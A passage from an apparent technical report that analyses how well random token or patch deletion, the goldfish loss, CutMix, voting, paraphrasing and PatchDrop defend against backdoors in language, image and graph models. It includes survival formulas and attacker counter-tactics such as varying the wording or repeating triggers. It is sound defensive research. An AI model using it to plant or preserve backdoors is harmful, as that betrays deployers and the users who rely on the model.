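Now suppose the shop leaves the prompts alone and drops a quarter of the response tokens from the loss. The attacker's web address is eight tokens long, so all of it stays in the loss in only about 10% of the poisoned responses. But each of its tokens still counts in about 75 of the 100 responses, so the model can learn one token from some responses and the next from others. The chance of dropping the same token from all 100 responses is negligible, whether the shop draws its mask once or at every pass.

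Repeating "quillon" makes no difference here because the model reads every copy anyway. If the loss also covers the prompt, as it usually does in pretraining, the mask may leave the trigger itself out of the loss. This doesn't protect the model either, because the model only has to recognise the trigger, not write it.

### The goldfish loss

Dropping tokens from the loss has an established use, which is to stop language models from reciting their training data. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed a version called the goldfish loss:

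L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ based on all the tokens before it. The mask Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. On average, the mask drops one token in every k, so k = 4 drops a quarter. When the model later reproduces the text, it has to guess each dropped token, and a wrong guess makes its output diverge from the original.

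The effect grows with the length of the output. Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each memorised token with 99.9% probability. It recites 256 tokens without a mistake 77% of the time. If it has to guess every third token and gets 95% of its guesses right, the figure falls to about 1%. Over 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%. Backdoor outputs are often short, so errors have less chance to accumulate.

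How the mask chooses tokens matters when a text appears many times in the training data. A random mask drops different tokens from each copy. If it drops one token in four on average (k = 4), the chance that it drops a given token from all of five copies is 0.1%, so the model soon trains on the entire text. A static mask drops every k-th token by position, but copies of a news article on different websites start at different positions, so the mask falls on different words.

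Hans and colleagues therefore used a hashed mask. A hash function turns the preceding h tokens into a number, and the mask drops the next token if that number falls below a threshold. The same h tokens always produce the same decision, so every copy of a passage loses the same tokens. If h is 7, the model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power", because the mask could drop "Power" every time. Hans and colleagues suggest 13, because two texts rarely share a run of 13 tokens unless one copies the other.

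In their harshest test, Hans and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model reproduced 84 of the articles exactly when trained with the ordinary loss, and none when trained with the goldfish loss at k = 4. In a more realistic test, they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that each appeared 50 times. At k = 3 and k = 4, the model's continuations of those passages were mostly no closer to the originals than those of a model that had not been trained on them.

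The random mask did only slightly worse than the hashed one. This is surprising because, over 50 copies, a random mask at k = 4 leaves each token in the loss about 38 times, which one would expect to be enough for the model to memorize the passages.

### What a hashed mask could do to the attacker's link

Unlike a random mask, a hashed mask could hide part of the attacker's web address in every poisoned response at once. Suppose all 100 responses use the same wording, with at least 13 identical tokens before the address. With h = 13 and k = 4, the mask drops the same tokens from all of them and has a 90% chance of dropping at least one of the eight tokens in the address. The model would have to guess that token, and a wrong guess would produce a dead link.

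The attacker can avoid this by varying the words just before the address. The 13 tokens before any part of the address then differ between responses, so the mask drops different parts. With five different wordings, the chance that some token of the address is missing from all of them is less than 1%. Many backdoors also don't depend on an exact string. A model can answer in German or stop refusing harmful requests in many different ways, so no single missing token would prevent either behaviour.

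These conclusions follow from how the mask works, not from experiments. Hans and colleagues measured how well models reproduced clean text, but they did not plant a backdoor.

### A replication with 2% of tokens dropped

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, repeated the goldfish experiments with larger models and longer texts. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, of which 2% came from old books. Some book passages appeared once and others up to 128 times. They used a hashed mask with k = 50 and h = 50, so the loss skipped only 2% of the tokens.

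To measure recall, they gave a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original. They scored the match with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish model stayed below 0.4. Recall still tended to increase with model size and number of exposures.

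The table compares performance on ordinary tasks. Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns show accuracy on multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary loss | 18.71 | 40.4% | 68.1% | 33.4% | 71.0% |
| 1B, goldfish | 18.96 | 40.4% | 67.7% | 32.1% | 71.1% |
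| 3B, ordinary loss | 15.42 | 46.1% | 73.7% | 38.4% | 74.0% |
| 3B, goldfish | 15.01 | 46.0% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 73.7% |
| 8B, ordinary loss | 13.15 | 49.7% | 76.0% | 42.2% | 75.5% |
| 8B, goldfish | 12.44 | 50.3% | 76.9% | 43.0% | 75.6% |

The differences are small, and their direction varies. The gains of the largest goldfish model, which Xu and colleagues find exciting, may be due to chance, because training on 2% fewer predictions is unlikely to improve a model.

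The more tokens the goldfish loss drops, the more text a model must process to train on the same number of predictions. At k = 4, Hans and colleagues had to use 26.7 billion tokens to train their model on 20 billion predictions. The model then reached nearly the same loss on new text as an ordinary model trained on 20 billion tokens. The main drawback of the goldfish loss is therefore the extra computing, as long as there is more text to train on.

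A 2% mask is enough to interrupt a long recitation, because it drops about ten of every 500 tokens. It would do very little to an eight-token address. Even if the wording never changed, the mask would have an 85% chance of dropping none of the eight tokens.

### Reciting a text and responding to a trigger

A model can learn the content of a text without being able to recite it. Hans and colleagues conclude that the goldfish model could still leak paraphrases of its training data. When they compared meanings instead of exact words, its continuations scored 75% for similarity to the original articles, compared with 97% for a model trained with the ordinary loss and 5% for one not trained on them. Paraphrases may be acceptable for copyright, but a paraphrase of "buy from this other shop instead" serves an attacker just as well as the original.

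Recitation also depends on position, but a backdoor doesn't have to. Xu and colleagues found that models recited much less when the prompt began even slightly after the start of a training passage. By contrast, Souly and colleagues planted their German-language backdoor with the trigger at random positions in the training texts.

In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish memorising a whole sample, as when a model recites a document, from memorising an element, such as a word, phrase, sentence structure or style. A backdoored model has memorised an element that occurs in many different samples and always goes with the same output. The goldfish loss interferes with memorising whole samples, which a backdoor doesn't need.

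They also prove a result about how recurrence strengthens a backdoor. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new triggered texts < error on triggered training texts + √((ln d + ln(1/δ)) / (2Nₑ))

"Error" means that the model fails to give the attacker's output. Nₑ is the number of training texts that contain the trigger, and d is the number of different models that training could produce. As Nₑ grows, the last term shrinks and the backdoor carries over more reliably to new texts. For a one-word trigger, deleting a fifth of the words reduces Nₑ by a fifth, which increases the last term by only 12%. Deleting half the words increases it by 41%.

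The theorem gives the direction of the effect but no usable numbers. The proof assumes two labels and a finite set of possible models. For a modern network, d is so large that the last term exceeds 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. The formula also sets only an upper limit on how badly a backdoor can fail, so it can't prove that a rare trigger will fail. Wang and colleagues state the result in terms of frequency, the share of training texts with the trigger, but the formula uses the number of those texts, not the size of the dataset.

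In their experiments, they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify 6,920 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with a rare word as the trigger. With up to 25 poisoned sentences, the attack success rate was below 50%. With about 59, or 0.85% of the data, it was 89%. It reached 95% when 1% of the data was poisoned, and 100% from 5% upwards.

These figures suit word deletion better than the deletion of whole examples, because word deletion keeps the dataset the same size. If an attacker poisoned 5% of the sentences, or 346, deleting 80% of all words would leave the trigger in about 69. In the experiments, that many poisoned sentences gave an ASR of 95%. Reducing the number to 25 would require deleting 93% of all words, leaving one or two words of a typical 20-word sentence. The estimate is rough because sentences that lose the trigger stay in the training set, some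 with false labels.

Some triggers have no single word to delete. Wang and colleagues also tested a particular sentence structure as a trigger, with an ASR of 90%, and a Biblical style, with an ASR of 80%. Random deletion would probably blur such a trigger without removing it, because traces of the style remain in the surviving words. This reasoning doesn't apply to deliberate removal by a defender who has identified the trigger.

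### Does dropping tokens work by training the model less?

Leaving tokens out of the loss reduces how much the model trains on the poisoned data, which can stop a backdoor if the reduction is large enough. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) found in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, learned its main task first and the trigger later. They tried to stop training between these two stages by making fewer passes over the data, lowering the learning rate or limiting how much of the model could change.

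One experiment on film reviews used a small trained add-on module that passed all its changes through a bottleneck. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 8%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. Training for one or two passes over the data instead of ten also reduced ASR sharply in most cases. The main exception was a sentence-structure trigger in news articles, perhaps because it altered the texts so much that the model learned it early.

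Wang and colleagues later tested this approach on film reviews. Against a one-word trigger, it reduced ASR from 100% to 11% and clean accuracy from 93.2% to 92.7%. Against the sentence-structure trigger, it reduced ASR from 93% to 42% and clean accuracy from 92.1% to 91.6%.

These results suggest that a heavy mask might delay a backdoor, but a light one is unlikely to. Going from ten passes to two removes 80% of the training, whereas a goldfish mask removes 25% at k = 4 and 2% at k = 50. Hans and colleagues also advise training for longer, or on larger batches, to make up for the dropped tokens. With a fixed dataset, that means more passes over the poison, which could cancel the delay.

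None of these experiments deleted words at random from poisoned training texts. For images, there is a more direct test.

### Cutting patches out of images

Developers of image classifiers often remove random patches from training images to make their models more accurate. Cutout blanks out a square, and random erasing fills a rectangle with noise or a plain colour. CutMix fills a rectangle with a piece of another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. If 20% of the picture comes from a photo of a cat and the rest from a photo of a dog, the label becomes 20% cat and 80% dog.

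These methods can all cover a trigger, but they often miss it. In a common version of CutMix, the rectangle can have any area up to the whole image, and its centre can fall anywhere. That works out to about a one-in-two chance of covering a given pixel in the centre of the image, and about one in eight for a pixel in the corner. The training program draws a new rectangle on every pass, so a trigger covered on one pass is usually visible on the next. CutMix can also copy the trigger into a clean image, along with part of the attacker's label.

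Borgnia and colleagues proposed CutMix as a defence against backdoors. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested it using the same settings, to compare it with their own method of separating clean images from poisoned ones. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with six backdoor attacks. Five of the attacks poisoned 5% of the training set (2,500 images). The sixth, a clean-label attack, poisoned a quarter of the images in one class (1,250 images).

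| Trigger | ASR with CutMix | Clean accuracy with CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| Pattern made separately for each image | 100% | 94.9% |
| Reflection added to the image | 99.9% | 95.4% |
| Small patch, clean-label | 1.1% | 96.1% |

CutMix did not help against the first five. Without any defence, the small patch, the blended pattern and the warping had ASRs between 98.3% and 100%. CutMix failed against the blended pattern and the warping because they affect the whole image, so any uncovered part still carries the trigger. It also failed against the small patch, the one trigger it could cover completely.

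The clean-label attack had an ASR of 99.9% on the same type of network without a defence, so CutMix appears to have worked here. But the attack was already fragile, reaching only 7.2% and 2.3% on two other types of network with no defence. The attacker also adds noise that makes the images harder to recognise, so that the model relies on the patch instead. CutMix may have disrupted this effect without covering the patch very often.

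CutMix raised clean accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points in the four attacks for which Gao and colleagues also report the same network without a defence. Removing image patches is therefore much better for clean accuracy than dropping training images, and a developer might well use it for the accuracy gain alone.

The test's 2,500 poisoned images did favour the attacker, because a patch attack needed far fewer in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier. CutMix might do better against an attacker with only 100 images, but a patch in the corner would still be visible in roughly 88 of them on each pass, and in all 100 at some point during a full training run.

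## Does deleting prompt tokens disable the trigger in a finished model?

Suppose the shop's finished model has the backdoor, and the shop deletes each token of every customer's question with probability p. The backdoor can then work only if enough of the trigger remains.

### The chance that a trigger survives

The survival probabilities are the same as for words deleted from training prompts. If each token is deleted independently with probability p, a one-token trigger survives with probability 1 − p, and a trigger that needs all t of its tokens survives with probability (1 − p)^t. If the attacker includes c copies of a one-token trigger and any one of them is enough, the trigger survives with probability 1 − p^c. If the attacker repeats a whole phrase of t tokens c times, at least one copy survives intact with probability 1 − (1 − (1 − p)^t)^c.

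| Tokens deleted | One token | Three tokens, all needed | Three copies of one token | Three copies of a three-token phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 99.7% | 94% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 99.2% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 88% | 33% |

These figures are calculated, and the column that applies depends on the backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that use several triggers and activate only when every trigger token is present. This requirement makes accidental activation much rarer, but it also makes these attacks the easiest to disable by deletion. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) uses a common test set-up that scatters four rare words ("cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq") through a text. If any one of them is enough to activate the backdoor, deleting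 10% of the words removes all four in only one of every 10,000 prompts. The paper also uses a fixed sentence, "I watch this 3D movie", as a trigger, and all five words survive a 10% deletion 59% of the time.

The formulas for phrases may overstate how well deletion works, because they assume a damaged trigger does nothing. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses from backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), triggers still worked when long stretches of text separated them, so deleting the words in between wouldn't help.

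The trigger's position matters for some backdoors. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) studied a backdoor in a model trained to forget certain material. The trigger still worked when reworded or abbreviated, but putting three to seven irrelevant tokens in front of it weakened it considerably. Random deletion can't exploit this weakness if the trigger is at the start of the prompt, because deleting later words doesn't move it.

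### Voting over several shortened prompts

The shop could make several randomly shortened versions of the same question, give each one to the model, and use the answer that most versions produce. Suppose the trigger survives in each version with probability s, and the model gives the attacker's answer when it survives and the correct answer when it doesn't. With an odd number n of versions, the attack success rate (ASR) is the chance that the trigger survives in more than half of them:

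ASR = Σ C(n, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(n − k), summed over all k greater than n/2

The table applies this to a one-token trigger and 11 versions.

| Tokens deleted | ASR with one shortened prompt | ASR with a vote over 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.97% |
| 20% | 80% | 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 1% |

Voting helps only if the trigger survives in fewer than half of the versions. If it survives in more than half, voting helps the attacker, because the versions that still contain the trigger outvote those that don't. For a one-token trigger, the shop has to delete more than half of the tokens in every question. For a trigger whose t tokens are all needed, it has to delete more than 1 − 2^(−1/t) of the question's tokens, which is 21% for three-token triggers and 13% for five-token triggers. If the prompt contains three copies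 of a one-token trigger and any one is enough, the figure rises to 79%.

This calculation assumes only two possible answers. The shop's model writes free text, and its genuine answers will differ in wording from one version to the next, while the attacker's link is always the same. If the shop picks the most common response, the link could win with well under half the votes.

Voting offers some protection against an attacker who tries repeatedly. If the shop deletes 80% of the tokens and uses a single shortened prompt, a one-token trigger works only 20% of the time, but an attacker who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Voting over 11 shortened versions of each prompt cuts that chance to 11%. A customer who types the trigger by accident would probably ask only once.

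### A direct test on LLaDA

Cao and colleagues tested random deletion on the backdoored LLaDA-8B-Instruct model described at the start of the report. They removed 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the tokens in each question and generated the answer as usual. Besides ASR, they measured the pass rate of both the backdoored model and a clean one on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the answers from 1 to 5 using a reference answer as a guide, and a score of 4 or more counted as a pass.

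When less than 10% of the tokens were removed, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in most cases. Removing more reduced it "to some extent", but removing 10% or more also lowered the clean model's pass rate from 85% to below 70% and the backdoored model's from 82% to below 60%. Cao and colleagues conclude that random deletion is not an effective defence against their attack.

The attack success rate is about what the formula predicts for a one-token trigger, which would survive a 5% deletion 95% of the time. The clean model's pass rate on the utility test fell by more than 15 percentage points, which is too much to be chance. With 256 questions, a pass rate of around 80% has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

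The survival formula also suggests why quality falls so quickly. If the model needs two particular tokens to answer a question, both survive a 10% deletion 81% of the time. Multiplying the clean model's original pass rate of 85% by 81% gives 69%. This is only an illustration, since real questions vary and a model can often guess a missing word. But it shows why random deletion works poorly against a one-token trigger, which needs only that token to survive, while a question such as "Can I return a lamp without the box?" needs several.

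The backdoored model lost more quality than the clean one, although the two had started only about three points apart, and the paper doesn't explain why. Tests on a clean model may therefore underestimate how much quality this defence takes from a backdoored one.

The experiment covered only one family of models, and the attacker controlled the training, which may have made the backdoor harder to disrupt. Cao and colleagues also designed the defences themselves, because none were established for this kind of model, and they had little reason to make them as strong as possible. Training a model to answer questions with missing words might reduce the loss of quality, but it would not change the trigger's chance of surviving.

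### Rewriting the prompt instead

Cao and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct paraphrase each prompt before the backdoored model read it. The trigger in this test was an emoji.

| | ASR | Pass rate | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 100% | 82.8% | 4.32 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 94.9% | 66.4% | 3.96 |

Paraphrasing lowered ASR by only 5 points and the pass rate by 16. In an example from the paper, the rewritten question still contained the emoji. Preserving a prompt's meaning does not require removing a harmless-looking symbol. The shop could tell the paraphrasing model to remove emojis and rare words, but the shop would then be guessing what the trigger looks like, which random deletion is meant to avoid.

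*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposed two milder random changes for text classifiers. One deletes a single character from 30% of the words, excluding common words such as "the". The other replaces 30% of the words with guesses from the language model BERT. Both should preserve more of the meaning than deleting whole words. But with either change, a one-word trigger has roughly a 70% chance of being left unchanged, so voting over several altered versions would again favour the attacker.

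### Deletion in chat models

Most chat models generate text from left to right, unlike LLaDA. The survival formulas still apply because they depend only on the prompt, but the loss of quality could be larger or smaller than in LLaDA.

*Probe before You Talk* (2025) tested a related method on language models trained to refuse harmful requests. The method deletes the words of a prompt one at a time and checks whether the response suddenly changes, which would suggest that the deleted word was a trigger. According to the paper, the method can't handle triggers of several words, and deleting a key word from a harmful request can change the response even when there is no trigger, presumably because the request no longer looks harmful. Random deletion would have the same side effect. A model that would have refused the full request might answer the shortened one, and losing a word such as "not"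 could turn a harmless question into one the model refuses.

### Changing the suspicious words more often

Uniform deletion mostly removes words that have nothing to do with the trigger. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that concentrates its changes where a trigger is suspected. The method borrows from fuzzing, which tests software by giving it many slightly altered inputs.

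The defence is designed for a model that an attacker has backdoored during pretraining and the user has then fine-tuned on clean data. It divides each incoming text into segments and tries small changes in them, such as inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping words. It measures how much each change shifts the model's output probabilities and looks more closely at the segments where changes have the largest effect. It then makes random changes throughout the text, with a higher probability in those segments. Finally, 20 copies of the model, each with a little random noise added to its weights, classify the altered texts and vote.

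The table gives results for BERT on film-review sentences, with three attacks that plant the backdoor in different ways. Text-CRS, an existing defence, also makes random changes but doesn't first look for suspicious segments. It did better than two similar methods in the same comparison.

| Defence | ASR, RIPPLe attack | ASR, LWP attack | ASR, BadPre attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
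| None | 92% | 89% | 87% | 92% |
| Text-CRS | 56% | 53% | 49% | 84–85% |
| Targeted text changes, no noise in the weights | 51% | 45% | 28% | 82–92% |
| Noise in the weights, no text changes | 49% | 39% | 23% | 82–91% |
| Both | 45% | 34% | 19% | 82–92% |

Targeting the changes worked better than spreading them out, though against the RIPPLe attack the difference was only 5 points. Adding noise to the weights worked slightly better than changing the text. With the noise added, changing the text reduced ASR by only another 1 to 5 points across the three datasets that He and colleagues tested. Someone who can alter the model's weights can therefore get most of the protection without changing the prompt.

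The clean accuracies are much better than one might expect from Cao and colleagues' pass rates. Sorting reviews into positive and negative is easier than answering questions, and depends less on any single word. In the RIPPLe experiment, the full defence still lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and TextGuard lowered it by about 17. He and colleagues attribute TextGuard's loss to how it splits sentences among its models.

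The ASR figures are more useful for comparing defences than as absolute rates, because some of the test sentences must already have had the attacker's label, and a correct prediction on those counts as a successful attack. The undefended model's ASR and its accuracy on triggered sentences add up to about 140%, which is possible only if some predictions matched both the correct label and the attacker's label.

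### A certificate for altered prompts

He and colleagues also prove a guarantee. It differs from the certificates for voting over subsets of the training data, because it covers a number of altered tokens in the prompt, not a number of poisoned training examples. The prediction stays the same if

P − (1 − ω^t) > 0.5

P is a lower limit on the probability that the ensemble's members vote for the correct answer, ω is the probability of altering each token in the suspicious segments, and t is the length of the trigger in tokens. The term 1 − ω^t is the probability that at least one trigger token is left unaltered. It has the same form as the formula for repeated triggers because the proof assumes the worst case, in which any one unaltered token is enough to activate the backdoor.

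Even when all 20 models agree, P is only 86% at a confidence level of 95%. To certify a prediction, the defence then has to alter each suspicious token with at least 64% probability against a one-token trigger, and at least 86% against a three-token trigger. Deleting 10% of the tokens uniformly could never give a certificate. Raising the probability from 50% to 90% multiplies the trigger length the defence can cover by 6.6, which is the theoretical advantage of concentrating the changes on suspicious tokens.

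But this only works if the search has found the trigger. He and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss sophisticated or unfamiliar triggers. The proof also assumes that the model with noisy weights already agrees with a clean model on ordinary inputs, which they expect to be only approximately true. The certificate therefore depends on more assumptions than those for training subsets, which apply regardless of what the trigger looks like or where it is.

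The paper's published results also conflict with each other. On the film reviews, certified accuracy is 79% when an attacker can alter 10% of the tokens and 54% when the attacker can alter 50%. But the paper reports that no test sentence could withstand changes to more than 48.6% of its tokens, so certified accuracy at 50% should be zero.

### Triggered stories and meaningful triggers

He and colleagues also applied the full defence to Llama-3-8B, which generates text from left to right. They gave it backdoors that made it write violent stories or give offensive replies in conversation.

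| Task | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Coherence with defence | Coherence of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story | 92.3% | 28.4% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 89.7% | 25.7% | 4.2 | 4.3 |

People rated coherence from 1 to 5. These results are far better than those Cao and colleagues got with random deletion, but they come from the whole method, including the noise in the weights, so we can't tell how much changing the prompt contributed. The paper also defines its vote for fixed labels, so it is unclear how 20 different stories become one.

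The defence helped much less when Llama-3-8B classified texts after the BadPre attack. It improved on the undefended model by at most 10% in relative terms, because that model already resisted the attack fairly well. He et al. suggest that larger models may be harder to fool with such triggers. But the same model obeyed the trigger about 90% of the time in the story and conversation tests, which is evidence against this as a general rule.

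In another test, words such as "not" served as triggers, and the defence reduced ASR from 94% to 32%. In one example, the backdoored model classified "The movie is not worth watching" as negative, and the defence restored the label to positive. He and colleagues count this as a success because the original sentence had no "not". But if a real reviewer had written that sentence, the defence would have misread a clear complaint. Whether it is right to delete a meaningful word depends on who put it there, which neither random deletion nor a search for influential words can determine.

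### Triggers made of sentence structure or style

A trigger made of sentence structure or style has no single word to delete. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes one made by rewriting a text into a rare sentence structure while keeping its meaning. The structure is a subordinate clause and a comma, followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase. For example, "This lamp is too dim for reading" might become "When you want to read, this lamp is too dim".

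If a 10% deletion removes "want" from that sentence, the opening clause and the comma remain. The model may recognise the pattern from any of several clues, so the trigger behaves more like several copies of a trigger than like a phrase that needs every word. Even if the model relied entirely on the opening "When", the trigger would survive as often as any other single word. Deleting enough words to destroy the structure would also destroy the question.

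A longer text can contain more copies of the trigger. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, the attacker rewrites every sentence of a long message into a rare sentence structure or a Biblical style. Random deletion would have to disguise the structure or style of every sentence. *Lethe* also describes attacks in which the topic of the text is the trigger. To disable that trigger, deletion would have to obscure the topic, and the model couldn't then answer the question.

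The measurements support this reasoning only weakly. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) reports that a perplexity-based defence works against trigger words but not well enough against whole sentences or syntactic triggers. That defence is targeted, so it doesn't test random deletion. He et al. provide a closer comparison, using three kinds of trigger that each affected about 30% of the text.

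| Trigger | ASR without defence | ASR with targeted changes and noise | Share of the original ASR that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several inserted pieces of text | 85.3% | 32.8% | 38% |
| Shuffled word order | 88.5% | 35.6% | 40% |
| Rare sentence structure | 91.2% | 42.1% | 46% |

The syntactic trigger remained the most effective against this defence and the three others compared, but the difference was small and partly present before any defence was applied. The RIPPLe attack, which uses rare words as triggers, still had an attack success rate of 45% against the same defence on the same kind of film reviews, so how the attacker plants a backdoor can matter as much as whether its trigger is a word or a structure.

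## Can the poison be found and dropped on purpose?

Random deletion can also help locate the trigger. A developer makes many small random cuts to an input and records how the model's output changes. An attacker wants the trigger to control the output whatever else the input contains, so removing it should change the output sharply, while removing an ordinary word or a corner of a photograph usually shouldn't. The developer can then drop the suspicious part on purpose and keep everything else.

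Measuring requires much less deletion than voting. Against a one-token trigger, voting requires deleting more than half of each prompt's tokens, whereas measuring works even if only a few versions lack the trigger. If the shop makes 20 versions of a question, each with a random 10% of its tokens deleted, there is an 88% chance that at least one lacks "quillon", and in that version the attacker's link should disappear.

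### Dropping tiles from an image

A vision transformer is an image model that cuts a picture into a grid of small tiles and processes them much as a language model processes words. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, used this in an early defence called PatchDrop. The model first classifies the whole image. The defender then drops some tiles at random, classifies what remains, and repeats this T times with new random cuts. The score is the number of trials in which the predicted label changes:

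F(x) = Σ 1[label of x in trial t ≠ label of the whole image], summed over the T trials

The defender decides how many changes are too many by calculating the same score for fewer than 1,000 clean images and taking the 90th percentile. Any new image with a higher score counts as triggered. With an 8 × 8 grid, dropping about 10% of the tiles worked well on all the datasets.

PatchDrop suits triggers that are small patches, because they sit in only one or a few tiles. Dropping tiles sometimes removes the trigger, and the model then returns to the correct label. The real object usually covers many tiles. On two of the three datasets, a vision transformer lost little accuracy even with almost half of the image missing.

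A trigger blended over the whole image, such as a faint reflection, is still present in whichever tiles remain. For such triggers, Doan and colleagues shuffled the tiles instead of dropping them. Shuffling makes a dog hard to recognise, but the backdoored model still responds to a shuffled reflection. An image is therefore suspicious if its predicted label changes less often than the 10th percentile for clean images. Since the defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect, she runs both tests and flags an image that fails either.

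The table gives the results for one vision transformer.

| Dataset | Patch trigger: triggered images caught | Patch trigger: clean images flagged | Reflection: triggered images caught | Reflection: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 16.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 94.9% | 1.2% | 84.1% | 4.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 90.9% | 12.3% |

Doan and colleagues write that their method flags fewer than 3% of clean images on vision transformers under the patch attack, but they also report a figure of 35% for TinyImageNet. That is more than the thresholds should allow, since each should flag at most about 10% of clean images. Part of the reason may be that missing tiles reduced accuracy more on TinyImageNet, so clean images changed labels too. The method also flagged between 11% and 37% of clean images from CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, on the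 three convolutional networks (an older type of image model) that they tested.

They also used the test to clean a training set. They trained a model on poisoned data for 50 passes, removed the images that the test flagged, and trained again on the rest. For a vision transformer and a patch trigger, this cut ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 10%, about the level of random guessing with ten classes, and to about 0.5% on the other two datasets. Accuracy fell by about 1% at most. ResNet18, a convolutional network, lost between 2% and 6% of its accuracy because the test discarded more of the clean images.

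A defender can also look for the trigger instead of deleting data at random. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) used a heat map to find the part of an image that most influenced the prediction, then covered it with a black square. On one vision transformer, this cut ASR from 61.4% to 16.4%, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.9%. These triggers cover only about 2% to 5% of an image, so a randomly placed square would usually have missed them. On three convolutional networks, the heat map did not single out the trigger, and ASR changed by 6 points or less while accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points. The method also assumes that the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is.

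### Dropping links in a graph

Random deletion has been used most thoroughly as a measurement on graphs, in which edges (such as citations) join nodes (such as scientific papers). A graph neural network classifies a node partly by the features of its neighbours. To plant a backdoor, an attacker attaches a trigger, such as three fake nodes, to some of the training nodes and gives those training nodes the label he wants. Later he can attach a similar trigger to any node to get the same label.

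Removing the edge to the trigger should therefore change the model's prediction. In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first tried removing each neighbour in turn. This exposed triggers attached by one edge but not by two, because the second edge kept the trigger connected. It was also slow on graphs with many edges.

Random dropping avoids both problems. The defender trains a model on the poisoned graph, then makes K thinned copies of the graph, removing each edge with probability β. If β is 0.5, both edges to a trigger disappear in a quarter of the copies, so over 20 copies this happens at least once 99.7% of the time. The score for node i is

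s(i) = Σ KL(pᵢ, pᵢᵏ), summed over the K copies

Here pᵢ is the list of class probabilities the model gives with all edges in place, and pᵢᵏ is the same list for copy k. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two lists are and is zero when they are identical. Zhang and colleagues call the total the node's prediction variance.

The method only works if clean nodes stay fairly stable when they lose half their edges. To achieve this, Zhang and colleagues ignored the node's own features during the test and used only those of its neighbours. They prove that, under some assumptions about the features, random dropping then leaves a clean node's representation in one layer of the network unchanged on average. They also limit how far a single copy can stray from that average:

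P(distance ≥ t) ≤ 2M × exp(−d t² / (2ρ²B²M))

M is the number of features, d is the number of neighbours left, B is the largest value a feature can take, and ρ measures how strongly the layer can amplify its input. The limit tightens quickly as d grows, so clean nodes with few neighbours are the most likely false alarms.

The defender can set the threshold without clean data. She ranks the nodes by score and assumes the top node has the label the attacker wants. She then goes down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats every node above that point as poisoned. This rule always flags at least one node, even in an unpoisoned graph.

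Zhang and colleagues found two problems with deleting the flagged nodes. Some poisoned nodes escape detection, and even a model trained on clean data can assign a node to the attacker's class if the trigger imitates the neighbours of a genuine member of that class. On Cora, a small network of papers, such a trigger worked on a clean model 35% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. They therefore kept the flagged nodes and trained a new model, which learns from the other nodes as usual, but for each flagged node, training lowers the probability of the attacker's class.

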